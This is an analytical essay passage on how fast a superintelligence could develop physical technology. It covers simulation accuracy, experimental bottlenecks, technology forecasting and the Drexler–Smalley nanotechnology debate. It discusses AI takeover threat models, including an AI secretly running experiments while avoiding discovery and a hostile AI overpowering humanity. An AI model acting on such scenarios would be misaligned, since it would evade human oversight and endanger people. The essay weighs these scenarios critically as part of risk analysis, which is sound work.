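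Microsoft researchers have weakened this trade-off with Skala, a functional that a neural network learned from data. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes its training on about 400,000 energy differences, most of them from small-molecule calculations that take a great deal of computing time. Skala's average error on a standard set of chemical problems is 2.8 kilocalories per mole, against 3.2 for the best hybrid in their comparison. The hybrids they timed took three to six times as long as Skala to evaluate the missing term.

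Chemists usually want errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole, because reaction rates depend exponentially on energy. At room temperature, an error of E kilocalories per mole in the energy barrier of a reaction changes its predicted rate by a factor of

e^(E/0.59)

Skala's average error on a set of 76 reaction barriers is 1.75 kilocalories per mole, which corresponds to a factor of about 19 in the predicted reaction rate. An enzyme designer could use Skala to rule out hopeless candidates, but she would have to measure how fast the others work. Skala also makes much larger errors on some other problems. Its error averages 8.2 kilocalories per mole for the energy differences between differently shaped cages of 60 carbon atoms, compared with 2.4 for a hybrid functional from the 1990s.

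Skala has worked reasonably well on some problems outside its training. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026) applied it to solids, although it was trained only on atoms and molecules. For 13 forms of ice, its energies came within about 0.3 kilocalories per mole of those from a method that needs much more computation. Its band gaps for 15 materials were off by 0.43 electronvolts on average, about the same as for widely used hybrfunctionals. An error of that size would be 38% of silicon's band gap of 1.12 electronvolts. The band-gap calculations used measured atomic positions. When Skala was used to calculate the spacing of the atoms, it systematically put them too close together.

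A simulator that is better on average may be worse at predicting the quantity a designer needs. Trushin and Kühne (2026), in *Beyond the Ground State*, tested Skala on molecules that have absorbed energy, another case outside its training. These molecules have two main kinds of excited state, singlets and triplets. For 12 small molecules, Skala's errors in the energies of both kinds were less than half those of three conventional functionals. But two of the three predicted the gap between the singlet and triplet energies more accurately, and this gap matters to designers of light-emitting materials. Those two functionals underestimated both energies, so their errors largely cancelled when one energy was subtracted from the other.

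Machine-learned force fields save far more time. They are trained on many earlier calculations to predict the forces between atoms directly, leaving out the electrons. In May 2025, Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released Open Molecules 2025, which contains more than 100 million such calculations and took six billion processor-hours to compute. Force fields trained on it run about 10,000 times faster than density functional theory. However, as Luise and colleagues point out, a force field inherits the errors of the calculations it was trained on, and one without electrons cannot predict a band gap.

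A superintelligence might find much better approximations than these. Nobody has proved that a fast and accurate one exists for every material, but a designer can choose materials and shapes that her methods predict well, as engineers do when they build a bridge from ordinary steel. A commenter on a 2022 debate about this question similarly argued that an AI could avoid proteins whose folding is hard to predict and build a larger machine out of simple, predictable ones.

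### What no calculation can supply

An exact solution of the Schrödinger equation would describe an ideal crystal, but a factory works with a particular piece of material. Its properties depend on its impurities, temperature, pressure and the arrangement of its atoms. For example, replacing one silicon atom in a million with phosphorus makes silicon conduct electricity roughly a million times better. A designer cannot work out by reasoning alone how much phosphorus a given wafer contains, but a technician can measure the wafer's resistance in seconds with a simple probe. Similarly, the fatigue life of the aluminium bracket depends on its worst scratch or hidden void.

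Manufacturers deal with this by purifying their materials and controlling their processes until one wafer is nearly the same as the next. Designers can also allow for variation. Both approaches require first knowing which variations matter, which engineers have often learned from parts that failed.

### Amdahl's law

Some waiting therefore remains, and even a small amount can dominate a project once thinking becomes fast. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the underlying argument about parallel computers in 1967. If a share p of a job becomes k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

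1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/k)

| Share of the project spent thinking | Thought 10 times faster | Thought 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 909 |

If a far more capable designer could do nine years of thinking in eight hours, a ten-year project that is 90% thinking would shrink to one year and eight hours. The year would be spent waiting for experiments, deliveries and construction.

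Thinking can take far less than 90% of a project's time. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after the virus's genetic sequence became public. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Moderna spent most of the 11 months in between manufacturing the vaccine and testing it in people, including in a trial with 30,000 volunteers. An infinitely fast designer would have saved two days out of 342, though better planning could have shortened other stages.

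Yudkowsky and Soares, who accept this kind of limit, compare it to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, so the whole trip becomes only 2.5 times faster. But they argue that a clever shopper would also find ways to spend less time in the shop. If better thinking makes the tests m times faster as well, the formula becomes

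1 ÷ ((1 − p)/m + p/k)

With p at 90%, k at 10,000 and m at 10, the ten-year project would take about five weeks. The dispute is therefore mostly about how large m can be.

### Ways to wait less

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest reusing old data, running many quick tests at once and building devices that work under several hypotheses. They also suggest looking for a faster test that is just as reliable, or combining several tests, though the results are then hard to separate. They add that a designer can build a device that does the experiments for her, such as a single bacterium with the genes to make every drug she wants to try. This would replace a long series of laboratory orders.

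Human engineers already do much of this, so it is possible to estimate what some of these methods gain.

A machine that bends a metal sample about 17 times a second needs ten weeks to complete 100 million cycles. An ultrasonic machine, which vibrates a small sample 20,000 times a second, needs about 80 minutes. To a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, those waits would feel like 1,900 years and a year and a half. But fast vibration heats the metal, requires small samples, and doesn't speed up corrosion, so an engineer needs some slow tests to know when she can trust the fast ones.

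If a quick test is right 70% of the time, the majority result of 25 such tests is right about 98% of the time, provided their errors are independent. If the tests share a flaw, such as leaving out the salt water that the product will be exposed to, they can all be wrong in the same way.

**Combined tests.** Suppose a metallurgist wants to know how seven possible additions affect the strength of an alloy. She could make one plain alloy and seven others with one addition each. Statisticians have known since the first half of the twentieth century that she would learn more from eight alloys that each contain a different combination, chosen so that every addition appears in four of them. She can then measure each effect by comparing the four alloys that contain the addition with the four that don't. This is as precise as making each of the one-at-a-time alloys four times, which would take 32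 tests. The method works if the effects add up, but if two additions help only in combination, she may wrongly credit a third.

A superintelligence could interpret much messier combinations than this. But each method still depends on an assumption about how the material behaves, and someone has to check any new assumption the slow way at least once.

### What the historical examples support

Yudkowsky and Soares offer the Human Genome Project as an example of intelligent people removing bottlenecks. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, saving 13% of the time and 10% of the money. The pace within the project is better evidence for their view, because the laboratories used better machines and methods to produce most of the draft sequence in about 15 months, ending in mid-2000. Over the next two decades, the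 cost of sequencing a genome fell from about $100 million to under $1,000. Experiments can therefore become far cheaper, but this reduction took several generations of new machines, each of which people had to build and test.

Designers test less when tests are expensive, as they are for space probes. Software engineers can keep running unfinished programs to see what breaks, but a probe has to work the first time it reaches Jupiter, and it usually does. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that careful thought can replace trial and error. But space agencies also test their probes on the ground for years. When engineers exposed part of the James Webb Space Telescope to the noise of a simulated launch in 2018, screws and washers came loose from the covers of its sunshield. Mission designers also avoid novelty where they can. The Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, uses a radiation-hardened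 version of a processor from the late 1990s. Designers who must avoid failure tend to use parts with a long record, which is a poor strategy for building technology far beyond anything that exists.

Yudkowsky and Soares's strongest example is general relativity. Einstein published the theory in 1915, and astronomers first tested it on new data in 1919, when they used an eclipse to measure how the Sun bends starlight. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers did not need the eclipse measurements, because the theory already explained why Mercury's orbit shifts by 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's laws predict, a discrepancy astronomers had known about since 1859.

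The same discrepancy had earlier misled Urbain Le Verrier, who discovered it. He had correctly predicted the planet Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, so he also explained Mercury's orbit by an unseen planet, called Vulcan, which astronomers searched for over several decades. A better thinker might have found more reasons to doubt Vulcan, but the case shows how convincing a wrong explanation of old data can be. Relativity is also an unusually favourable example of what thought alone can achieve, because the theory has few free choices, whereas the behaviour of a new alloy depends on many details that no elegant theory determines.

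A GPS test satellite launched in 1977 carried a correction for Einstein's relativity that engineers could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about 20 days, found that the clock gained about 38 microseconds a day, within 1% of the prediction, and then switched it on. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite GPS, but they say that engineers gave the satellites two clocks, one with the correction and one without. The case is still a good example of building for two hypotheses, and it needed only one switch. Ten such uncertainties would need ten switches, and if they affected one another, the designer would also have to make sure that the device worked in all 1,024 combinations.

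### The case for trial and error

In *Contra EY* (2022), the blogger Nikita Sokolsky argues that no such method will spare an AI decades of experiments. He was responding to Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI orders proteins from a laboratory by email and they assemble into a tiny factory that works the first time. Sokolsky concedes that people sometimes build things very quickly, as when Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War. But such projects improved on decades of earlier work, and he thinks really new technologies are the better comparison.

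| Technology | Period that Sokolsky counts | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | start of the Wright brothers' work to mass production | 27 |
| Submarine | first working vessel to first sinking of a warship | 63 |
| Atomic bomb | Einstein's relativity paper to Hiroshima | 40 |
| mRNA vaccine | first synthetic mRNA to mass production | 36 |

He estimates from such cases that it would take at least 30 years before an AI could rely on robots instead of people for everything it needs. He notes that even a pencil depends on timber, graphite, rubber and metal from several countries.

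The table exaggerates how long the work took. Readers objected that few people were trying to build submarines for most of those 63 years, and that inventors often had to wait for better materials. Sokolsky's figure for aeroplanes is also wrong, since British factories built more than 5,000 Sopwith Camel fighters during the First World War, within 15 years of the first flight. The atomic bomb depended on nuclear fission, which chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938, six and a half years before the first explosion.

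The atomic bomb's designers trusted calculation for one version but not for the other. They were so sure of the uranium bomb, which fired one piece of uranium at another, that they never exploded a complete weapon of that kind before Hiroshima. They had planned a similar plutonium bomb, based on measurements of tiny samples made in a particle accelerator. In 1944 they measured the first plutonium from a reactor and found that its atoms split spontaneously far more often, so the planned bomb would have blown itself apart too early. They had to switch to a much more complicated design, which they tested in the New Mexico desert before using it. A superintelligence would presumably have foreseen the problem with reactor plutonium, since some physicists had already suspected it, but it would still have needed the measurement to know how bad the problem was.

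Sokolsky's argument about factories is harder to answer than his historical one. He quotes a commenter who points out that even highly automated factories make only a particular range of products and rely on people to load materials, adjust machines and finish the assembly. Turning raw material into a finished chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks. A superintelligence could design a faster production line, but existing factories would have to build the first one at their present speed.

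The physicist who used the band-gap example adds that errors accumulate when a plan depends on several new inventions in a row. Suppose a plan has five stages and each works first time with a probability of 80%. The whole plan then works first time with a probability of

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

If the designer can try each stage up to three times, with the same chance every time, the overall probability of success rises to 96%. Without retries, each stage would have to work 99.2% of the time to match that. A little trial and error can therefore replace a lot of foresight. But experiments take time and leave traces, and the physicist expects that an AI that had to experiment in secret would risk discovery with every test. An AI whose experiments people willingly carried out would not face that risk.

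### What one observation is worth

The number of experiments is only a rough guide, because one result can be far more useful than another. Bits of optimisation can measure how much choice a designer has over the outcome, so that ten bits let her bring about any one of 1,024 outcomes. On this measure, learning one more bit about the world can give her more than one extra bit of optimisation.

Suppose a machine builds whatever a million-bit file describes, but only if the file comes with the right 50-bit password. A designer who doesn't know the password has about one chance in 10¹⁵ of guessing it, so on average she controls about a billionth of a bit of the result. Once she learns it, she controls a million bits. Learning even one bit can roughly double her control. If the machine accepts only odd-numbered files or only even-numbered ones, she wastes half her attempts until she learns which.

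A result in control theory seems to contradict this. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) gives the limit

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I

Here ΔH_closed is the most that one action can reduce the uncertainty about a system's state when the controller observes the system, ΔH_open is the most it can reduce it when the controller sees nothing, and I is the information that the observation provides. Each bit observed removes at most one extra bit of uncertainty. This limit and the password result are both true because the limit is about how tightly someone can confine a system that starts in an unknown state, while the password example is about how many different results she can choose between.

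The password example applies when almost everything else is already in place. The machine exists, and the designer knows how to write the file. Ammonia production was in a similar position by 1909. Fritz Haber had shown that nitrogen and hydrogen would combine under pressure, but industry needed a cheap catalyst. The answer fits in one sentence, iron with small amounts of a few other substances, but chemists at the German company BASF ran thousands of experiments to find it. Much of the world's fertiliser depends on that catalyst.

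Such facts are valuable partly because they are hard to guess, and for the same reason each failed guess reveals little. A yes-or-no test that succeeds with probability q provides on average

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits of information. That is one bit when q is 50%, 0.08 bits when q is 1%, and almost nothing for a single guess at the password. A better designer gains twice from this. If she raises the success rate of her candidates from 1% to 50%, as designers of protein binders have nearly done, she needs fewer candidates and also learns about twelve times as much from each.

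### Automated laboratories

Robotic laboratories can already remove much of the waiting from physical testing. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which mixes and heats powders to make inorganic compounds, tried 355 recipes in 17 days. Its developers reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the data in 2024 and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with a more disordered structure than the targets. The lab's software had analysed the X-ray measurements incorrectly, and experts had to find the mistake.

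In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University described a laboratory that collects at least ten times as much data in the same time as the group's earlier method. The earlier system mixed chemicals in a thin tube and waited up to an hour for the reaction to finish before measuring the result. The new one changes the mixture continuously and takes a measurement every half second. The reactions themselves are no faster, so this is the kind of improvement that Yudkowsky and Soares expect from better thinking.

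OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger project in February 2026. GPT-5 designed experiments to make protein production outside living cells cheaper, and Ginkgo's robots carried them out. The robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, which led to a 40% cut in the cost of producing one test protein compared with the best earlier result. People still prepared and loaded the chemicals and improved the laboratory procedures.

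In a project like this, the number of rounds limits how quickly the work can finish. If each round took a week in the laboratory, six rounds would take six weeks even if the model's computation between rounds took no time. A superintelligence might need only two rounds, or might run more experiments in each. But all three laboratories handle small amounts of powder or liquid, and people equipped each one for a single kind of chemistry. To test a turbine blade or a new chip factory, an AI would first need somebody to build different equipment.

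## How well can future machines be predicted from present engineering?

No machine designed by a superintelligence is available to inspect, so forecasts of such machines start from what people have built, what physics allows, or how fast technology has improved. Each starting point needs its own assumptions, and writers on superintelligence often move from one to another without saying so.

Human achievements can set a lower bound on what AI could achieve. The Apollo programme put people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy announced the goal, with about 400,000 people working on it. An AI at least as capable as all of them, with the same factories, money and time, could do the same. Epoch AI reasons this way about a billion AI systems that each match the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. If they could build a technology within a few years, a billion smarter systems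 could too. The inference fails when the AI lacks something the people had, such as a launch site or willing suppliers. It also sets no upper bound, because better systems might easily do a task that expert-level systems cannot.

Engineers can use physics to show that a machine would work if it existed. To show that it can be built, they also need a sequence of tools, starting with present ones, in which each tool can make the next accurately enough. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a one-kilogram sphere of flawless diamond is much easier to describe than to make.

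A trend supports a forecast only while its causes continue. The US National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in a review of American nanotechnology research, noted that chip factories could then make wires 90 nanometres wide. If the smallest width kept halving every five years, factories would work at the scale of single atoms in about 40 years. On that trend, wires would be about 5.6 nanometres wide by 2026, but the narrowest on leading chips are roughly 10 to 12. After twenty years the industry is about five years behind the trend, even though similar companies pursued the same goal throughout. Superintelligent researchers would change the main driver of progress, so the new rate cannot be calculated from past data.

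### Exploratory engineering

Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of molecular nanotechnology, uses "exploratory engineering" to mean working out from known physics what could be built with tools that do not yet exist. *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, quotes him describing it as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law". Exploratory engineering can show that a machine is possible, but not when anyone will build it.

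Rockets are the standard example. According to Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), early twentieth-century engineers understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures. They lacked only the expertise and metalworking to build them. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(full mass ÷ empty mass)

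To reach orbit, a rocket needs a total speed change of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket must weigh about 8.5 times as much full as empty. Gunpowder gives at most about 1 kilometre per second, which would require a ratio of about 12,000. If the exhaust speed for hydrogen were really 20% lower, the ratio would rise only to about 14, which engineers can handle by building the rocket in stages. The conclusion that a hydrogen-fuelled rocket could reach orbit was therefore safe long before anyone could test it. A rocket first reached space 41 years after the prediction.

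The result for gunpowder did not rule out all solid fuels. Chemists later made much better ones, and in 1961 an American rocket that burned only solid fuel put a satellite into orbit. A calculation that one design works is enough to show that a machine is possible, but proving it impossible requires ruling out every design.

Drexler makes a similar point about how engineers differ from scientists. Farnam Street quotes him as saying that if several theories seem plausible, all but one must be wrong, whereas if several designs will work, success is assured. Engineers can also tolerate ignorance. In a passage from *Radical Abundance*, also quoted by Farnam Street, Drexler imagines predictions that are off by as much as 10% for unknown reasons. A scientist would want to know why, but an engineer can add a safety margin of 50% and move on.

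The safety margin on an estimate has to grow with the number of uncertain quantities in it. If an estimate multiplies ten quantities and each is 10% too optimistic, the result is too optimistic by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. A 50% margin would not cover that error. It also would not cover a type of failure that the calculation omits, such as buckling in a thin aluminium bracket.

Arthur C. Clarke proposed in 1945 that three satellites above the equator could relay radio and telephone signals around most of the world. A satellite about 42,200 kilometres from the Earth's centre circles once a day, so it stays above the same spot. Epoch AI estimates that his proposal came about 19 years before the technology. Clarke correctly predicted what the satellites would do, but he expected them to be space stations with crews, partly because somebody would have to replace burnt-out radio valves.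 The transistor made the crew unnecessary, so the satellites that were built looked different from the ones he had described.

### How often such forecasts come true

Epoch AI admits that it chose these examples to support its case. If Tsiolkovsky's and Clarke's proposals were among only twenty equally careful ones, the method has a good record, but if there were two thousand, it may not. In the 1970s the physicist Gerard O'Neill worked out how to build space colonies for thousands of people from lunar material. He hoped to see the first within decades, but nobody has started building one. No law of physics rules out such a proposal, so a supporter can always describe it as not yet built rather than as a failed prediction.

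Some researchers have scored whole lists of predictions, which avoids picking only the successes. Richard Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, examined a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Judges rated fewer than half of all the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those about computers and communications. In 2022, Arb Research scored hundreds of predictions by three science-fiction writers and found that Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov were right a little under half the time and Robert Heinlein about a quarter. The programmer Dan Luu scored a different group of futurists the same year and found most of them right no more than a tenth of the time.

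Epoch AI thinks the record of futurists does not look so bad, and adds that showing a plausible route to a technology is easier than predicting its date. The scores are only indirect evidence about that easier task, since most of the predictions included dates but no engineering calculations. The gap between computing and other fields in Albright's results is more useful, because it suggests that a good record in one field is no reason to trust forecasts in another.

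### Estimating one technology at a time

In July 2026 Epoch AI proposed making a separate estimate for each technology instead of general claims about what superintelligence could build. A researcher would choose one technology and define it exactly, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward. She would then state her assumptions about AI, including how many systems there are, how fast they run and which machines they control, and estimate how long development would take or what resources it would need.

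Existing studies come close to what Epoch AI wants, but most lack explicit assumptions about AI. For example, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg used a 1980s design for a self-copying probe and a procedure for dismantling planets to argue that humanity could within decades launch a project to settle the whole reachable universe. Epoch AI knows of only one public study that makes such assumptions. In it, Damon Binder designs a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and finds that the system could double in size on a scale of weeks.

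A simplified example shows how much the answer depends on the inputs. Suppose that developing nanotechnology requires a series of tools, each used to make the next, and that each tool takes people a year to design, plus some time to build and test. A designer thinking 10,000 times faster than people would finish a hundred years of design work in under four days, so nearly all the remaining time would be spent on building and testing.

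| Tools made one after another | Three months each | One month each | One week each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 years | 1.7 years | 5 months |
| 100 | 25 years | 8.3 years | 1.9 years |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But chemists and microscope builders could improve them, whereas no expert can say directly what a superintelligence could do. More AI workers would shorten the series only if they found a route with fewer tools or a faster way to make each one.

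One objection to the proposal is that predicting a superintelligence is like a beginner predicting a chess grandmaster's moves. Epoch AI accepts part of this but relies on a lower bound, what expert-level systems could do, which can be studied without imagining cleverer ones. A beginner can also predict that the grandmaster will win, because thousands of games under the same rules have shown how strong grandmasters are, but there is no comparable record of engineering by a superintelligence.

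### Molecular nanotechnology on paper

Molecular nanotechnology has the longest history of serious exploratory engineering among the technologies that catastrophe arguments mention. Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) describes machines made by mechanosynthesis, in which a device pushes reactive molecules together at a chosen spot so that they bond, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules meet by drifting through a liquid or gas. One of his designs is a planetary gear of about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as in a haemoglobin molecule.

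Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) lists the claims Drexler's book makes for mature systems. A factory could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours), and a production system could double itself in the same time. Its parts could have a tensile strength of 50 gigapascals, about six times that of the strongest commercial carbon fibre. The book printed this figure a billion times too high because of a unit error, which Drexler later corrected. Each assembling device would perform more than a million operations a second. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so at one atom per operation the factory would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices in parallel.

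Drexler chose designs he could analyse over ones that might perform better. His computers consist of sliding diamond rods because in 1992 their behaviour was easier to calculate than that of electronics at the same scale. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, he and Ralph Merkle later used less cautious assumptions to analyse a computer closer to the physical limits, which would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation. Drexler had also sketched a robot arm with millions of atoms, and a later atom-by-atom design needed only 2,596. If the calculations are right, the performance in *Nanosystems* is a lower bound on what such machines could do, but the calculations do not bound how long it would take to make them.

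Robert Freitas applied the same approach in 1998 to the design of an artificial red blood cell one thousandth of a millimetre across. Its main part is a tank of diamond or sapphire-like crystal that he calculated could withstand 100,000 atmospheres. His design fills the tank to only 1,000 atmospheres, which leaves a hundredfold safety margin. The device would still deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of red blood cells, enough for a person to hold their breath for about four hours.

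A rough check makes the figure plausible. A red blood cell has about 280 million haemoglobin molecules, each carrying four oxygen molecules, in a volume of about 90 cubic micrometres. That is about 12 million oxygen molecules per cubic micrometre. An ideal gas at 1,000 atmospheres and body temperature holds about 24 billion, or 1,900 times as many. Freitas's figure is an eighth of that, which leaves room for carbon dioxide and machinery, and allows for real gases being harder to compress than an ideal gas at such pressures.

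Freitas's design shows that red blood cells are far from the limit for carrying oxygen, at least if one ignores their need to grow and repair themselves. It does not show that anybody can make the tank, the pumps or the onboard computer. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and think it plausible that the exact design would not work. They claim only that some replacement for red blood cells could deliver oxygen hundreds of times more efficiently.

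### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and water

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued that Drexler's assemblers are physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces their letters to each other. Smalley had argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, he said, they would be too fat to fit and would stick to whatever they held.

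Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. He said an assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and need no separate support. Enzymes and ribosomes also guide reactions without fingers. Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from, and said that they work only in water, so a machine based on them could not make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern industry.

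Smalley's objection that enzymes need water was weak. Chemists had shown in the 1980s that many enzymes work in solvents with almost no water, and Drexler's proposed factories contained no enzymes. They would use conveyors and positioning arms instead of a liquid. Drexler argued that holding two molecules in the right position would prevent most unwanted reactions, because the wrong molecules would never meet.

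Smalley made a better objection in his last letter. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction, but not usually the intended one. The atoms have to move along a particular path, and a robot arm controls only a few of their movements. The list of reactions that work reliably might therefore be "a very, very short list". Drexler replied to this kind of objection that an engineer can change the molecules, the angle or the product. He relied on calculations in *Nanosystems*, but Smalley found them unconvincing. Neither man could point to an experiment that settled how many reactions work reliably.

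The National Research Council reviewed the subject three years later and described Drexler's work as using accepted science to analyse devices that nobody could yet build, perhaps in the tradition of Tsiolkovsky. But it concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speeds or energy efficiency that such factories would eventually achieve. It also warned that showing that a structure is stable does not show how to build it.

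The council's discussion of simpler self-assembly explains why error rates matter so much. If each step fails with a small probability ε, the chance of N steps without a mistake is about

e^(−εN)

With one error per thousand atoms, only about 3% of Drexler's 3,500-atom gears would be perfect, compared with 99.7% at one error per million. Even one error in 10¹⁵ would leave about 50 billion misplaced atoms in a kilogram of diamond, so any large product would have to tolerate some faults. Drexler's factory designs include spare components for this reason.

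Drexler has since called preliminary assessments by the US National Academy of Sciences favourable, which is generous because the council declined to judge what the technology could achieve. Open Philanthropy still found no scientific consensus in 2015, though most of the people it interviewed thought some form of the technology plausible in principle. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, expected it to work with only a limited range of materials. Richard Jones, then at the University of Sheffield, could not see how engineers would get from soft machines made of biological molecules to hard ones made of diamond, but he could not rule it out.

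Yudkowsky and Soares propose the same transition. Ribosomes make proteins, and proteins already help assemble non-protein materials such as bone. They infer that proteins could make small tools that move single atoms, and that those tools could make stiffer ones. Living cells already carry out the beginning of this route, but no one has yet demonstrated the step to diamond machinery.

### What experiments have shown

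In the early 2000s Freitas and Merkle organised the Nanofactory Collaboration, which aimed to build an assembler out of diamond-like carbon. It planned to have massively parallel assembly by 2023 and commercial factories by 2030. Nearly all of its work was simulation. One study simulated a cage-shaped molecule that held a pair of carbon atoms between two germanium atoms and was meant to leave the pair on a diamond surface. It failed in four trials out of five, and a version with silicon in place of germanium always failed. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool worked every time. The simulations also showed that two such tools would fuse if they touched.

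Moriarty led the only experimental team. His group gave up on diamond after ten months because it could barely image the surface and so could not tell whether an operation had worked. The group switched to silicon and flipped pairs of surface atoms with a mechanical push. The computational physicist who made the band-gap comparison reviewed this history in 2023 and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current pace, if they were possible at all.

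Experimenters have since achieved one of the missing steps on silicon. A scanning tunnelling microscope forms an image from the tiny current between a sharp tip and a surface, but researchers rarely know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. Merkle, Morin and colleagues (2025), at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, reversed this setup by putting tall molecules of known structure on a surface. These molecules act as tips that image a flat silicon chip above them, and they can also carry cargo.

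*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) describes how the company used this method at 4 kelvins, about −269 °C:

1. The researchers start with silicon whose surface is covered in hydrogen, which keeps it from reacting.
2. They expose two unsatisfied silicon bonds at a chosen spot.
3. They bring that spot to a molecule carrying a pair of carbon atoms, then approach and retreat repeatedly to find the depth at which the pair transfers.
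4. They check the result with a fresh molecule.

Researchers placed carbon pairs in patterns and joined more pairs to them to form short chains. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) covers removing atoms as well as placing them. According to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, the company's researchers have removed chosen hydrogen and silicon atoms, and Freitas and Merkle co-authored the main papers.

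These experiments contradict the strongest version of Smalley's claim, because they mechanically formed the intended carbon bonds at chosen places without water or enzymes. But they demonstrated only a few reactions at 4 kelvins, and the evidence so far comes from the company's own papers. A chain of carbon atoms on silicon is also much simpler than a diamond gear, and no machine has yet made any part of another machine in this way.

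The history gives some support to both sides of the dispute about AI. Years of simulation had not removed the practical problem of imaging diamond, but researchers got around it by choosing silicon and redesigning the microscope, which required mostly thought and a modest laboratory. Only a few small groups have tried, so slow progress may reflect a lack of effort as much as the difficulty of the task.

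A working nanofactory would not show that Yudkowsky and Soares's self-copying machines could live in the open on sunlight and air. Drexler told Smalley that his factories contain no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots, and Open Philanthropy reports that Drexler considers his analysis of factories more certain than his earlier account of free-moving assemblers. A factory can have pure materials, outside power and a sealed interior. A device in the open would have to collect its own materials and keep air and water away from its reactive tools, which stray hydrogen can ruin. Algae show that self-copying in the open is possible, but they use the soft chemistry that diamond machines are supposed to surpass.

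### Do catastrophe arguments need machines like these?

Cotra's forecast that superhuman AI agents would develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two would require more engineering progress than the other forecasts. Based on the table above, this is possible only if the series of tools is short or each tool takes a few weeks at most. Drexler wrote that the path to his factories "will not be short", though he had human researchers in mind. Cotra's agents would also be inventing better successors and faster ways to test, so the time per tool might fall.

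For spacecraft, the bottleneck is energy. Accelerating one tonne to 90% of the speed of light takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ joules, roughly a fifth of the energy humanity uses in a year, and better design cannot reduce that figure. But if solar power could double every four weeks, it would grow about a thousandfold in 40 weeks. Whether a year or two is enough would then depend on when robots could build the first solar plants without people.

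In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano doubts that events would happen in the order Yudkowsky describes. He argues that AI systems able to overpower humanity with nanotechnology would not arrive in today's world, because weaker systems would come first and would either defeat people by more ordinary means or greatly advance human research. In the second case, the new system would face defenders with much better technology than ours. The best reply is that earlier systems help the defenders only if people can trust them and use them in time. A project a few months ahead could also be the only one to have crossed an important threshold, such as self-copying. Christiano's argument is about the role of exotic technology and does not imply safety, because in one of his two outcomes AI causes a catastrophe without such technology.

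Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that inventing a technology takes much less time than putting it to use. Factories took about four decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to rearrange their buildings and ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. In their view, people became powerful mainly through technology rather than better brains, so a very intelligent system would not automatically be powerful.

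The electricity example involves many separate firms, each with old buildings and reluctant staff. An AI developer that owned automated factories could redesign them all at once, and a hostile AI would not need the rest of the economy to adopt anything. But somebody would first have to build those factories with existing equipment, and customers, regulators and suppliers could slow construction. People became powerful through technology they had to invent, so a system that invented faster would gain power faster, to the extent that invention depends on thought.

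Yudkowsky and Soares use nanotechnology to illustrate how much technology could improve within the laws of physics, but they say their case does not depend on it. They expect a superintelligence to find something at least as powerful, though not necessarily nanotechnology.

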